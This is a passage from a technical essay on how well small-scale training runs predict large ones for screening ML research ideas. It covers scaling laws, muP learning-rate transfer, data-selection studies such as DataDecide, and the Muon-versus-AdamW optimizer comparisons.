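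Labs also have to estimate c, and Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026) note in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling* that researchers often can't do enough pilot runs to estimate it well. If an AI lab runs both tests on 20 ideas and finds a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.77. If c is 0.07, 1,000 cheap tests are worth fewer than two perfect ones, and if c is 0.77, they are worth about 100.

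### Why estimation has a ceiling and selection does not

A well-known result about cheap tests looks much less encouraging. It applies when a lab wants to know the average gain of a whole group of ideas, perhaps to decide whether to continue a line of research. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization*, describe a method for this called multi-fidelity Monte Carlo. The lab runs both the cheap test and the full-scale test on a small random sample of ideas, and only the cheap test on many more. If the small sample did better than the rest on the cheap test, its full-scale average probably overstates the group's, so the lab adjusts it downwards. The resulting estimate is right on average even if the cheap test is biased.

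Let w be the compute of a cheap test as a fraction of a full one. With the best division of the budget, the expected squared error, relative to spending the same compute on full tests alone, is

(√(1 − c²) + c√w)²

At c = 0.9 and w = 1/1,000 this comes to 0.216, so the lab needs about 4.6 times less compute for the same accuracy. Even if the cheap test used no compute, the saving would rise only to 1/(1 − c²), or 5.3-fold. At c = 0.5 that limit is 1.33-fold, and if the cheap test takes a tenth of the full test's compute, using it makes the estimate slightly worse.

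The ceiling exists because the cheap test accounts for only part of the variation in true gains. At c = 0.9, that part is c², or 81%. If cheap tests are free, the lab can run enough of them to average out this part completely. The cheap results contain no information about the other 19%, so only full tests can average it out, and the lab still needs 19% as many of them as before.

A lab selecting an idea can look for one whose predictable part is high without measuring the other 19%, which is as likely to help as to hurt. Each new idea it screens is also another chance to find something better, whereas in estimation one more cheap result only refines an average the lab already knows well. This is why the same cheap test can save 340-fold in selection but at most 5.3-fold in estimation. The 5.3-fold ceiling is therefore a poor argument against screening, although it applies to a lab that needs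 to know how large its gains are.

### Confirming the best candidates at full scale

Few labs would adopt an idea based on one small-scale result. They would first test the most promising ideas at full scale, then adopt the best of those. *Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics* (Nagaraja and David, 1994) derives the distribution of the best true value in such a shortlist. The table gives approximate values for 1,000 ideas, again assuming that each small-scale test uses a thousandth of the compute of a full run, and that full-scale tests are perfectly accurate.

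| Ideas given a full test | Total compute (full runs) | Average gain, c = 0.5 | Chance that the shortlist includes the best idea, c = 0.5 | Average gain, c = 0.9 | Same chance, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 2.7 s | 21% | 3.2 s | 85% |
| 30 | 31 | 2.9 s | 38% | 3.2 s | 97% |
| 100 | 101 | 3.1 s | 65% | 3.2 s | over 99% |
| All 1,000 (no screening) | 1,000 | 3.2 s | 100% | 3.2 s | 100% |

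Full tests of the shortlist help most when the cheap test is poor, because the shortlisted ideas still differ a great deal in ways the cheap test missed, which the full tests can reveal. At c = 0.5, ten full tests raise the average gain from 1.6 s to 2.7 s. That matches the gain from about 160 perfect tests but uses only the compute of 11. In the earlier example, where the average idea does 2 s of harm, the ten full tests turn an expected loss of 0.4 s into an expected gain of 0.7 s.

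A full test can reject a bad idea that passed the screen, but a good idea that the screen rejected never gets a full test. At c = 0.5, the best of the 1,000 ideas misses a shortlist of ten about four times out of five. A longer shortlist would reduce this risk, and *Joint distribution of maxima of concomitants of subsets of order statistics* (Joshi and Nagaraja, 1995) shows how to calculate how long it must be for its best member to come close to the best idea overall.

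Adding more cheap screens in between is less effective. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, good candidates are those in the top tenth, and each screen passes only those that score in the top tenth. A single screen with a correlation of 0.9 tests 14 candidates for every good one it finds. Three successive screens, each with a correlation of 0.6, test 70, because each rejects some good candidates that the others would have passed.

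Still, losing the best idea does limited harm under the normal distribution. The shortlist of ten achieves 2.7 s out of a possible 3.2 s, because a batch of 1,000 ideas contains many that are nearly as good as the best.

### The winner's curse

The idea with the best result in a small-scale test is usually worse than it looks, even if the test is right on average about each idea. If three ideas have no effect and the test's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three results will average 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are far apart. This still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

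If each cheap result in the screening model is the true gain plus an independent error, the cheap results have a standard deviation of s/c. The winner's cheap result then averages s·m(N)/c, while its true gain averages c·s·m(N). If s is a 1% saving of compute and c is 0.5, the winner among 10 ideas appears to save 3.1% on average but really saves 0.8%. With 1,000 ideas, it appears to save 6.5% and really saves 1.6%. Testing more ideas therefore finds a better one, but also increases the overstatement from 2.3 percentage points to 4.9.

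The correction is to multiply each result's difference from the average idea by c². If every idea had the same test, this would make the lab's expectations more realistic without changing the ranking. When tests differ in quality, the ranking can change. An apparent gain of 4% at c = 0.5 shrinks to 1%, while an apparent gain of 2% at c = 0.9 shrinks to 1.6%, so the second idea is more promising. An automated system that collects results from runs of many sizes has to make this adjustment, or it will keep favouring the ideas with the worst tests.

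### When a few ideas carry most of the value

Huge gains are practically impossible under a normal distribution, but they may be more common in research. Suppose one of the 1,000 ideas is a breakthrough with a true gain of 20 s. If the cheap test measures it the same way it measures the others, even a test with c = 0.5 among the ordinary ideas will find it. The test's errors have a standard deviation of 1.7 s and the best ordinary idea will score about 6.5 s, so the breakthrough will score highest every time.

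Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied this situation in online experiments, where a company shows a new version of a product to some users and compares the results. If very large gains are rare enough, the company should run a few big tests, because small ones seldom provide enough evidence to change a decision. If the distribution of gains has very fat tails, it should run many small tests, because most of the value comes from a few very good ideas that a small test can detect. The tails are fat enough to favor small tests when the distribution's third moment (the average of the cubed gains) is infinite.

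In 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, Azevedo and colleagues found tails much fatter than that threshold. Bing's tests used about 20 million users on average, and they concluded that the company should have been running smaller tests on more ideas. Fat tails also change the correction for the winner's curse. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) recommends shrinking small measured effects aggressively. A very large effect is more likely to be real, so it needs less shrinking than the constant factor c² would imply.

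This is weaker support for cheap experiments than it looks, because a small test on Bing uses the same search engine and the same kind of users as a big test, so its errors are only noise. A small training run uses a different model from the large one, and the ideas that matter most at full scale may be ones that small models can't use, such as training a model to reason at length. If the breakthrough looks like an ordinary idea in small tests, it has a 1% chance of reaching a shortlist of ten, the same as if the lab had picked the ten at random. If it makes small models worse, it has almost no chance of making the list.

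Measuring c doesn't protect the lab against this. If one idea in a thousand is a breakthrough, a pilot study of 20 ideas has a 98% chance of containing none, so the measured c will usually describe only ordinary ideas. A lab could find a correlation of 0.9, screen efficiently for years, and still discard every breakthrough it tested.

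## When small training runs predict large ones

Researchers have measured how well small training runs predict large ones for several kinds of decision. In the best cases, the screening correlation c is about 0.9. Most of this evidence concerns forecasts for an unchanged recipe, a few numerical settings, or the choice of training data.

### Forecasting the loss of a larger run

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small runs in order to predict the loss of larger runs with the same recipe. The simplest version is

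loss = E + k · C^(−β)

where C is the training compute (a capital letter, unrelated to the screening correlation c). E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants k and β describe how far the loss is above E and how quickly it falls.

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap between the loss and E by the same factor. Suppose runs of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP reach losses of 3.00, 2.64 and 2.388. The drops are 0.36 and 0.252, so each drop is 0.7 times the one before. Continuing the pattern gives a loss of 2.00 at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand times the compute of the largest run. If the third loss had been 2.40, the same calculation would give 2.06. On the original curve, lowering the loss from 2.06 to 2.00 takes about five times as much compute. Because extrapolation magnifies small errors, researchers fit the formula to many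 runs rather than three.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Their formula has separate terms for model size and training text:

loss = E + A/P^u + B/D^v

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a small model, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. Researchers fit the five constants to bring the predicted losses as close as possible to the observed ones, giving less weight to outliers. If a lab always splits its compute optimally between model size and training text, the two penalties shrink at the same rate and combine into the single term k · C^(−β).

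The fit implied that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for its training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by using the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. The largest runs in one of their analyses used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so they had to extrapolate by a factor of about 190 to reach Gopher's 5.76 × 10²³. The predicted size was only approximate, since another analysis of the same runs put the best size at 40 billion parameters.

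Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had drawn a different conclusion from smaller runs. They recommended that a lab with ten times the compute use 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. Part of the difference came from the learning rate, which normally falls over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length and read off losses partway through, before the learning rate had finished falling. Those losses were higher than a completed short run would have reached, which made training on less text look worse than it is. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship between compute and loss bends slightly at larger sizes.

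*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting the recommendation had the same benefit as multiplying compute by 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2, and by 4 for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, so the flaw mattered more at larger scale. The corrected rule has lasted better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter barely changes under three interpretations of the original model sizes, which differ by up to 15.2%.

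The Chinese company DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the compute, according to König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. They add that several groups have found that the scaling laws behind such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same.

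If a lab has a forecast for its old recipe, it can compare the old recipe with a new one using one full-scale run instead of two. The forecast doesn't show whether the new recipe is better, so the lab still trains the new one at full scale, then compares its loss with the forecast. This works if the improvement is larger than the error in the forecast.

### Copying settings from a narrow model to a wide one

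Researchers have to choose a learning rate and several other settings before each run. A bad choice can ruin the run, and trying dozens of learning rates at full scale would take too much compute. The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one.

A learning rate that works in a narrow network can be too high for a wide one. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the *n* units in the layer below, where *n* is the network's width. At the start of training the weights are random, so many of the terms cancel out. But a training step moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, so the changes tend to add up. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate whatever the network's size, so the sum changes by roughly *n* times the learning rate. At the same learning rate, a step that changes the sum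 by 0.1 in a network of width 256 changes it by 3.2 in a network of width 8,192, which makes the wide network overshoot.

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives each type of layer its own rules for setting the learning rate and starting weights as a network gets wider. With Adam, it divides the learning rate by the width in the hidden and output layers, and it starts the output layer with smaller weights. It doesn't divide the learning rate in the input layer, which turns tokens into numbers, because that layer doesn't add up more terms as the network gets wider and would hardly learn at a much lower rate. With these rules, a training step has about the same effect at any width, so researchers can tune a narrow model and copy the settings to a wide one.

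Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, tested μP on several kinds of network. In a simple image classifier, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 with ordinary scaling, but stayed the same with μP. They then tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 by trying random settings on a 40-million-parameter model. The search used 7% as much compute as the full run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on benchmarks as the original GPT-3 model twice its size.

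Yang and colleagues report two flaws in this comparison. The rerun mistakenly used an older way of representing word positions, and the μP model used higher-precision arithmetic because of numerical problems. These differences may account for some of the improvement. Their test on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, is easier to interpret. Settings from a 13-million-parameter model reduced the loss of BERT-large from 1.731 to 1.683, while copying settings without μP made training fail.

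#### What later work confirmed and qualified

μP or something like it is now common in practice. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list several openly documented language models that use variants of it, and note that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes extensions to other optimizers and architectures. On the theoretical side, Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that the learning rate transfers in linear networks, which are much simpler than language models.

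The original method dealt mainly with width. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, by Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025), adds rules for changing the number of layers, the amount of data per step and the length of training. The team tuned a model with 50 million parameters and copied the settings directly to a run with about 600 times the compute.

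They also tried tuning 13 types of component separately instead of using the same settings throughout. At the small scale, the model with uniform settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separately tuned one. At the large scale, separate tuning made training only 1.32 times as fast. The small runs correctly showed which option was better, but the benefit was much smaller at the large scale. This isn't a problem for a lab that only wants to choose the better option, but a lab that multiplies together many gains from small runs will overestimate its progress.

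Kosson and colleagues dispute the usual explanation of why μP works. The theory assumes that the changes to the weights keep adding up in the way described above. In their experiments on language models, this advantage over random weights depended on width only briefly, at the start of training. After that, wide models didn't need smaller steps. Weight decay, which slightly shrinks all the weights at every step, kept training consistent across widths. Transfer works well if researchers keep weight decay separate from the learning rate, but poorly in standard software, where lowering the learning rate also weakens weight decay. On this account, μP mostly gives wide models a gentler start, and a longer warm-up period can largely replace it.

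Fitting a formula to the best learning rates from small runs is more direct than μP and may work better. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this using models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. In their formula, the best rate falls by about 14% each time the model doubles in size and by 22% each time the amount of text doubles. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. (These were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network.) The models that used the formula's learning rate did better than the μP models on tests of knowledge in English and Chinese. Both methods depend on small experiments, so this result is evidence only against μP.

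The best learning rate for a small model can fail to transfer to a larger one when the architecture is new. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that it did not transfer in nGPT, a recent variant of the Transformer, until researchers derived new scaling rules. The paper also describes continuing disagreement about transfer between models with different numbers of layers. An automated lab that invents architectures would have to derive such rules for many of them, or risk rejecting a good design because it was trained with the wrong learning rate.

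#### Why the best settings settle before the loss does

Transferring a learning rate from a narrow model to a wide one is useful only if the two have the same best learning rate but differ in some other way that makes the wide one worth training.

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, propose an explanation for why the best learning rate can carry over from narrow models to wide ones. They split the weight changes during training into the few directions that reduce the loss most and all the rest. In language models, the first group accounted for most of the improvement and behaved almost identically across widths, while the second reduced the loss further as models got wider. If the first group largely determines the best learning rate, a narrow model is enough to find it. Small errors in the learning rate also do little harm. Near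 the best setting, the extra loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the extra loss to a quarter.

Neither fact guarantees that small runs will predict large ones. Ghosh and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the best learning rate seemed stable up to width 8,192 and then shifted abruptly, even with μP. They also found that Muon, a newer optimizer, spreads its progress over many more directions than Adam does, so the explanation fits Muon less well.

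### Choosing training data

A learning rate is a single number, and researchers have some theory about how it should change with scale. They have much less theory about which web pages to include in the training data, so they have to rely more on small runs to choose them.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) measured how well small training runs predict which of two datasets will produce better larger models. The researchers used 25 datasets that differed in their sources and in how strictly they had been filtered or deduplicated. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. The datasets form 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the small models' results correctly predict which dataset gives the 1-billion-parameter models higher average accuracy on ten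 multiple-choice benchmarks, and guessing would score 50%.

Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly, using roughly a fiftieth of a large run's compute. If results are normally distributed, as the screening model assumes, decision accuracy equals 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π, so 80% accuracy corresponds to a correlation c of about 0.81. Screening 1,000 candidates at that level would be as useful as about 140 perfect tests and would use about as much compute as 20.

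Magnusson and colleagues tested eight versions of a method that trains models of several small sizes on each dataset, fits a scaling law to each dataset's results and compares the extrapolations. None gave better decisions for the same compute than comparing all the datasets at a single size. Extrapolation can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another at a larger scale, but errors in fitting the curves probably cancel out this advantage.

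Prediction accuracy also depends heavily on the benchmark. For ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, small runs gave useful predictions with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only runs that predicted much better than chance were partly finished runs of the target model itself.

#### Very small learning rates

DataDecide tested every dataset with the same training settings at a given model size. AI companies instead tune the settings of a large run to suit its data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, therefore argue that researchers should look for the dataset that will be best after tuning, and that standard small runs are bad at finding it. In one test, a 125-million-parameter model did better on DCLM, a well-known dataset, than on a version with more duplicates removed.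 Slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the order.

Researchers completed more than 20,000 training runs on 23 datasets, with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the large models separately for each dataset. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. With learning rates under 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model. They recommend learning rates of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

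These small models are worse than they would be with a normal learning rate, but they are better for comparing data. A simplified calculation for a single training step suggests why. If η is the learning rate, the loss on the test text changes by approximately

−η · (alignment) + ½η² · (curvature)

Alignment measures how much a step that helps on the training data also helps on the test text, and curvature measures how much the step overshoots. If the learning rate η is tiny, the η² term almost vanishes and the ranking depends on alignment, a property of the data that changes little between models. At normal learning rates, a dataset with better alignment can rank lower because its curvature suits that learning rate less well. Tuning the large model removes much of this disadvantage, so the small run underestimates how well the dataset would rank at full scale.

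Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for random-feature models, which are networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. For language models, the support is experimental. In the screening model, raising the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.92 makes 1,000 small-scale tests as useful as about 450 perfect ones, up from about 90, with no additional compute. Repeating the standard runs could not have produced this improvement, because the error came from low fidelity rather than noise.

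### Getting more information from the same small runs

Small models are too weak to answer many benchmark questions, so their scores stay near chance whatever data they were trained on. But a model that answers incorrectly may still have given the correct answer a probability of 20% instead of 5%. Magnusson and colleagues found that measuring this probability in small models raised decision accuracy above 80% on several benchmarks, including two programming tests, with 0.01% of the target compute. Measuring it didn't help predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

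In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell which benchmarks to trust. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training, both relative to the average score. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. A lab can calculate this ratio from small runs it has already done.

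They used the ratio to improve the benchmarks in three ways:

- Keeping only the 16 most informative subjects of MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.
- Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one raised it from 68.9% to 71.3% on an average of 30 benchmarks.
- Scoring models by the probability they give to the correct answer, instead of by whether they produce it, raised accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 77.0% to 83.7% for models with 150 million parameters.

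None of these changes requires a larger training run. The third had its largest effect on a mathematics benchmark, where decision accuracy rose from 51% to 90%. However, Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same score for small and large models, in this case the probability a model assigns to correct solutions. The 90% is therefore the small models' accuracy at predicting which large model will assign the higher probability, which is not quite the same as predicting which will solve more problems.

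#### Scoring small models on expert solutions

*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) presents rBridge, a method that uses a leading model to help evaluate small ones. The leading model writes a worked solution, and researchers measure how well a small model predicts each token. Tokens that the leading model was confident about count for more, because they tend to be steps of the argument rather than formatting or style.

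In tests on the 25 DataDecide datasets, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of up to 80.8% using two benchmarks of science and common-sense questions. Other measures needed 100 to 733 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. The smallest useful runs trained a model with 3.7 million parameters on 87 million tokens, which takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute.

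Koh and colleagues also used models with 1 billion parameters to predict the performance of models with 13 billion and 32 billion. Those are much closer to a realistic size, but the test was easier because it compared stages of training on a single dataset. The small models' results only had to predict how the large models improved with more text, rather than which dataset was better.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, took the same idea further by calculating 80 measures of how closely a model follows an expert's solution. The best one for choosing data was how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely guesses, with common tokens counting for more. With about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, this measure ranked over 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly. Matching that accuracy by comparing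 the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

An accuracy of 85% corresponds to a c of about 0.89, so 1,000 such tests would be as useful as about 300 perfect ones and take a hundredth of the compute of a single full run. The winner's curse probably inflates this accuracy somewhat, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 measures on the same datasets they used to report its accuracy. They also found that no single measure is best for every purpose, and they tested data selection only on simple multiple-choice questions, not on the hard reasoning problems that matter most for new models.

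Their measures can also shorten a run. They used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its benchmark accuracy after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute.

### Which decisions transfer, and how far

| Decision | Ratio of training compute | Result | Source |
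|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an unchanged recipe | About 1,000 | Accurate forecast for a 67-billion-parameter model | König and colleagues |
| Dividing compute between model size and text | About 190 | A model four times smaller beat its predecessor | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Learning rate and similar settings | About 600 | Settings worked without retuning | Mlodozeniec and colleagues |
| Dataset, by benchmark accuracy | About 50 | 80% of pairs correct | Magnusson and colleagues |
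| Dataset, with very small learning rates | About 60 | Rank correlation above 0.95 | Wang and colleagues |
| Dataset, by the best proxy metric | About 100,000 | Over 85% of pairs correct | Patel and colleagues |

The case for relying on small runs is strongest for training settings, because there are few of them, theory predicts how they should change with scale, and a small mistake does little harm. Small runs also predict the loss of large ones well, as long as the recipe stays the same. They are less reliable for choosing data. DataDecide tested 25 datasets, some of them very different from each other, so many of the pairs were easy to rank. A lab comparing slight variations on its best dataset should expect lower accuracy than DataDecide reports.

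The largest ratio in the table is for a small target model, which makes it less impressive. The biggest DataDecide runs used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took at least 10²⁵, over 10,000 times as much. These experiments show that a tiny model can substitute for a small one in decisions about data, but they don't test whether either can substitute for a frontier model.

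None of these studies ranks a varied set of new architectures or optimizers, the inventions people often have in mind when they imagine AI improving itself. Some inventions may also help, or outperform their rivals, only above a certain size. König and colleagues point out that proxy runs alone can't establish that their results hold at a larger scale. For each new kind of decision, a lab has to run at least some of the candidates at both sizes before it knows how far to trust the small runs.

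## When small training runs mislead

Apart from noise, small runs can mislead researchers for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing about the others.

### Curves that cross

An idea can lose at small scale and win at large scale if it makes loss fall faster as compute grows. Let x be training compute as a multiple of the small run's, and consider only the reducible loss, the part above the scaling law's minimum E. Suppose it follows these curves:

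baseline = 1.00 · x^(−0.050)

new method = 1.05 · x^(−0.055)

The new method starts 5% worse but improves slightly faster. At x = 1 its reducible loss is 1.05, which the baseline reaches at x = 1.05^(−20), or about 0.38, so the new method looks about 2.7 times less efficient at that size. At any size x, its compute-equivalent gain is 0.377 · x^0.1, which rises by 26% with every tenfold increase in compute.

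| Compute (x) | Baseline's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.95 |
| 17,000 | 0.614 | 0.614 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 1.5 |

A lab that ran only the small experiment would discard a method that is as useful at full scale as having 1.5 times the compute. The method would still be slightly behind in a run 10,000 times as large as the small experiment.

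The curves are invented, but their exponents are realistic. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) cites estimates as low as 0.05 for language models. With an exponent that small, a 2% change in loss is equivalent to a change of about 40% in compute, so tiny differences between curves correspond to large differences in efficiency. Epoch AI describes the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs as this kind of change in slope.

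#### Comparing slopes instead of points

One remedy is to train both recipes at several small sizes and compare how fast they improve. At x = 1, 10 and 100, the new method's reducible loss is 1.050, 1.038 and 1.026 times the baseline's. The ratio falls by about 1.1% with each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continues, the new method would overtake the baseline near x = 17,000. The six runs use 222 units of compute, compared with a million for one full-scale run.

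This works only if the measurements are extremely accurate. If random error lowers the measured ratio at x = 1 by half a percent and raises the ratio at x = 100 by the same amount, the fitted line puts the crossing at about 5 million, and the lab rejects the method. If the errors go the other way, the line puts the crossing at about 1,800.

Each run's reducible loss has to be accurate to about 0.2% for the predicted advantage at x = 1,000,000 to be twice its typical error. Adding runs at x = 1,000 and x = 10,000 relaxes this to about 0.5% and uses roughly 2% of the compute of a full-scale run. Repeat runs also help, because the error in the slope is noise, but they can't help if one of the curves bends beyond the largest run.

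#### A reversal that pretraining loss does not show

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that which of two optimizers did better in fine-tuning depended on the amount of pretraining data. AdamW, a version of Adam with its own form of weight decay, has long been the standard choice. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole rather than one number at a time. In nearly 600 runs with models of 30 million to 600 million parameters, Muon consistently achieved the lower pretraining loss.

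The order changed after fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a narrower task. With enough pretraining text, the AdamW models learned the new task better and forgot less of what they had learned in pretraining. On mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest models, but at only 10 for the largest. A lab using the usual ratio of about 20 would therefore prefer Muon if it tested 30-million-parameter models, but AdamW if it tested 600-million-parameter ones.

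Longer pretraining tests would not have revealed this reversal. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) trained a 130-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 19 times the usual amount, using Muon for some of the weights. Muon's advantage in loss narrowed to 0.017 but never disappeared. To catch the reversal, a lab has to fine-tune its small models too, at more than one size.

### Gains that shrink with scale

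An improvement can also stay positive but become too small to matter. Developers have often claimed that their new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues checked these claims by testing AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 520 million parameters, then a few of the best at 1.2 billion. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping whatever helped, until no further change did. They then calculated how much more text AdamW would need to match each alternative's loss.

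None of the optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Many claims of larger speedups came from comparisons with a badly tuned baseline. In a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer compared with the original recipe could therefore seem to double the speed of training without being any better than well-tuned AdamW.

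The remaining advantage shrank as models grew. The best optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at the smallest size but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon's average benchmark score was no higher than AdamW's. Wen and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 16 runs, and it predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Their tuning also shows how hard it is to reach the accuracy needed to compare slopes. They changed a setting only if doing so lowered the loss by more than 0.003. With a reducible loss of about 1, that threshold is about 0.3%, which is more than the 0.2% error allowable in the comparison of three small sizes.

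#### Whether the gains had to shrink

Qiu and colleagues argue that Muon's advantage over AdamW disappears because researchers choose poor settings for the larger models. Wen and colleagues had concluded that the learning rate was the only Muon setting that needed to change with scale. Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay matters just as much and should fall in proportion to the network's width. They tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. Muon then stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead used scaling rules that suit AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

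Some of the researchers who had measured the shrinking gains found another way to prevent the shrinkage. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, introduced Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update fixed throughout training. With Hyperball, Muon was 20–30% faster at 1.2 billion parameters, instead of about 10%, and the advantage grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way finished with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW model's. The researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so this result is weaker evidence than the tuned comparisons.

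A shrinking gain can therefore mean either that the idea is only useful in small models or that nobody has yet worked out how to scale it up. Researchers can't tell which until someone tries better settings. In this case, the small runs correctly showed that Muon was promising, and the larger runs gave too pessimistic a result. Developers of frontier models have since adopted it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon or a variant.

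#### Training time versus training data

The size of an optimizer's advantage also depends on how researchers measure the resources used in training. Wen and colleagues counted training tokens, and Qiu and colleagues left out the optimizer's own calculations, reasoning that a good implementation makes them a small part of the total. In *When Does Muon Actually Win? (2026)*, Muon beat AdamW on test loss in all 20 comparisons when both used the same data. When both had the same training time, AdamW won on the language models, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of Muon's training time.

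The overhead can matter for bigger models too. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested Muon on image-generating models with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its advantage per training step at every size, but its slower steps cancelled some or all of the benefit. A lab can avoid overestimating the benefit by timing a few steps at the full size, without completing a training run.

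### Short-horizon bias

Short runs tend to favour settings that reduce the loss quickly but do worse than others in longer runs. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, explain why this happens with learning rates. The loss is like a long, narrow valley with steep sides. With a high learning rate, random variation between batches of data makes the model bounce from side to side, which keeps the loss high, but the model also moves quickly along the valley floor. Lowering the rate reduces the bouncing, so the loss drops almost at once, but the model then moves slowly along the floor.

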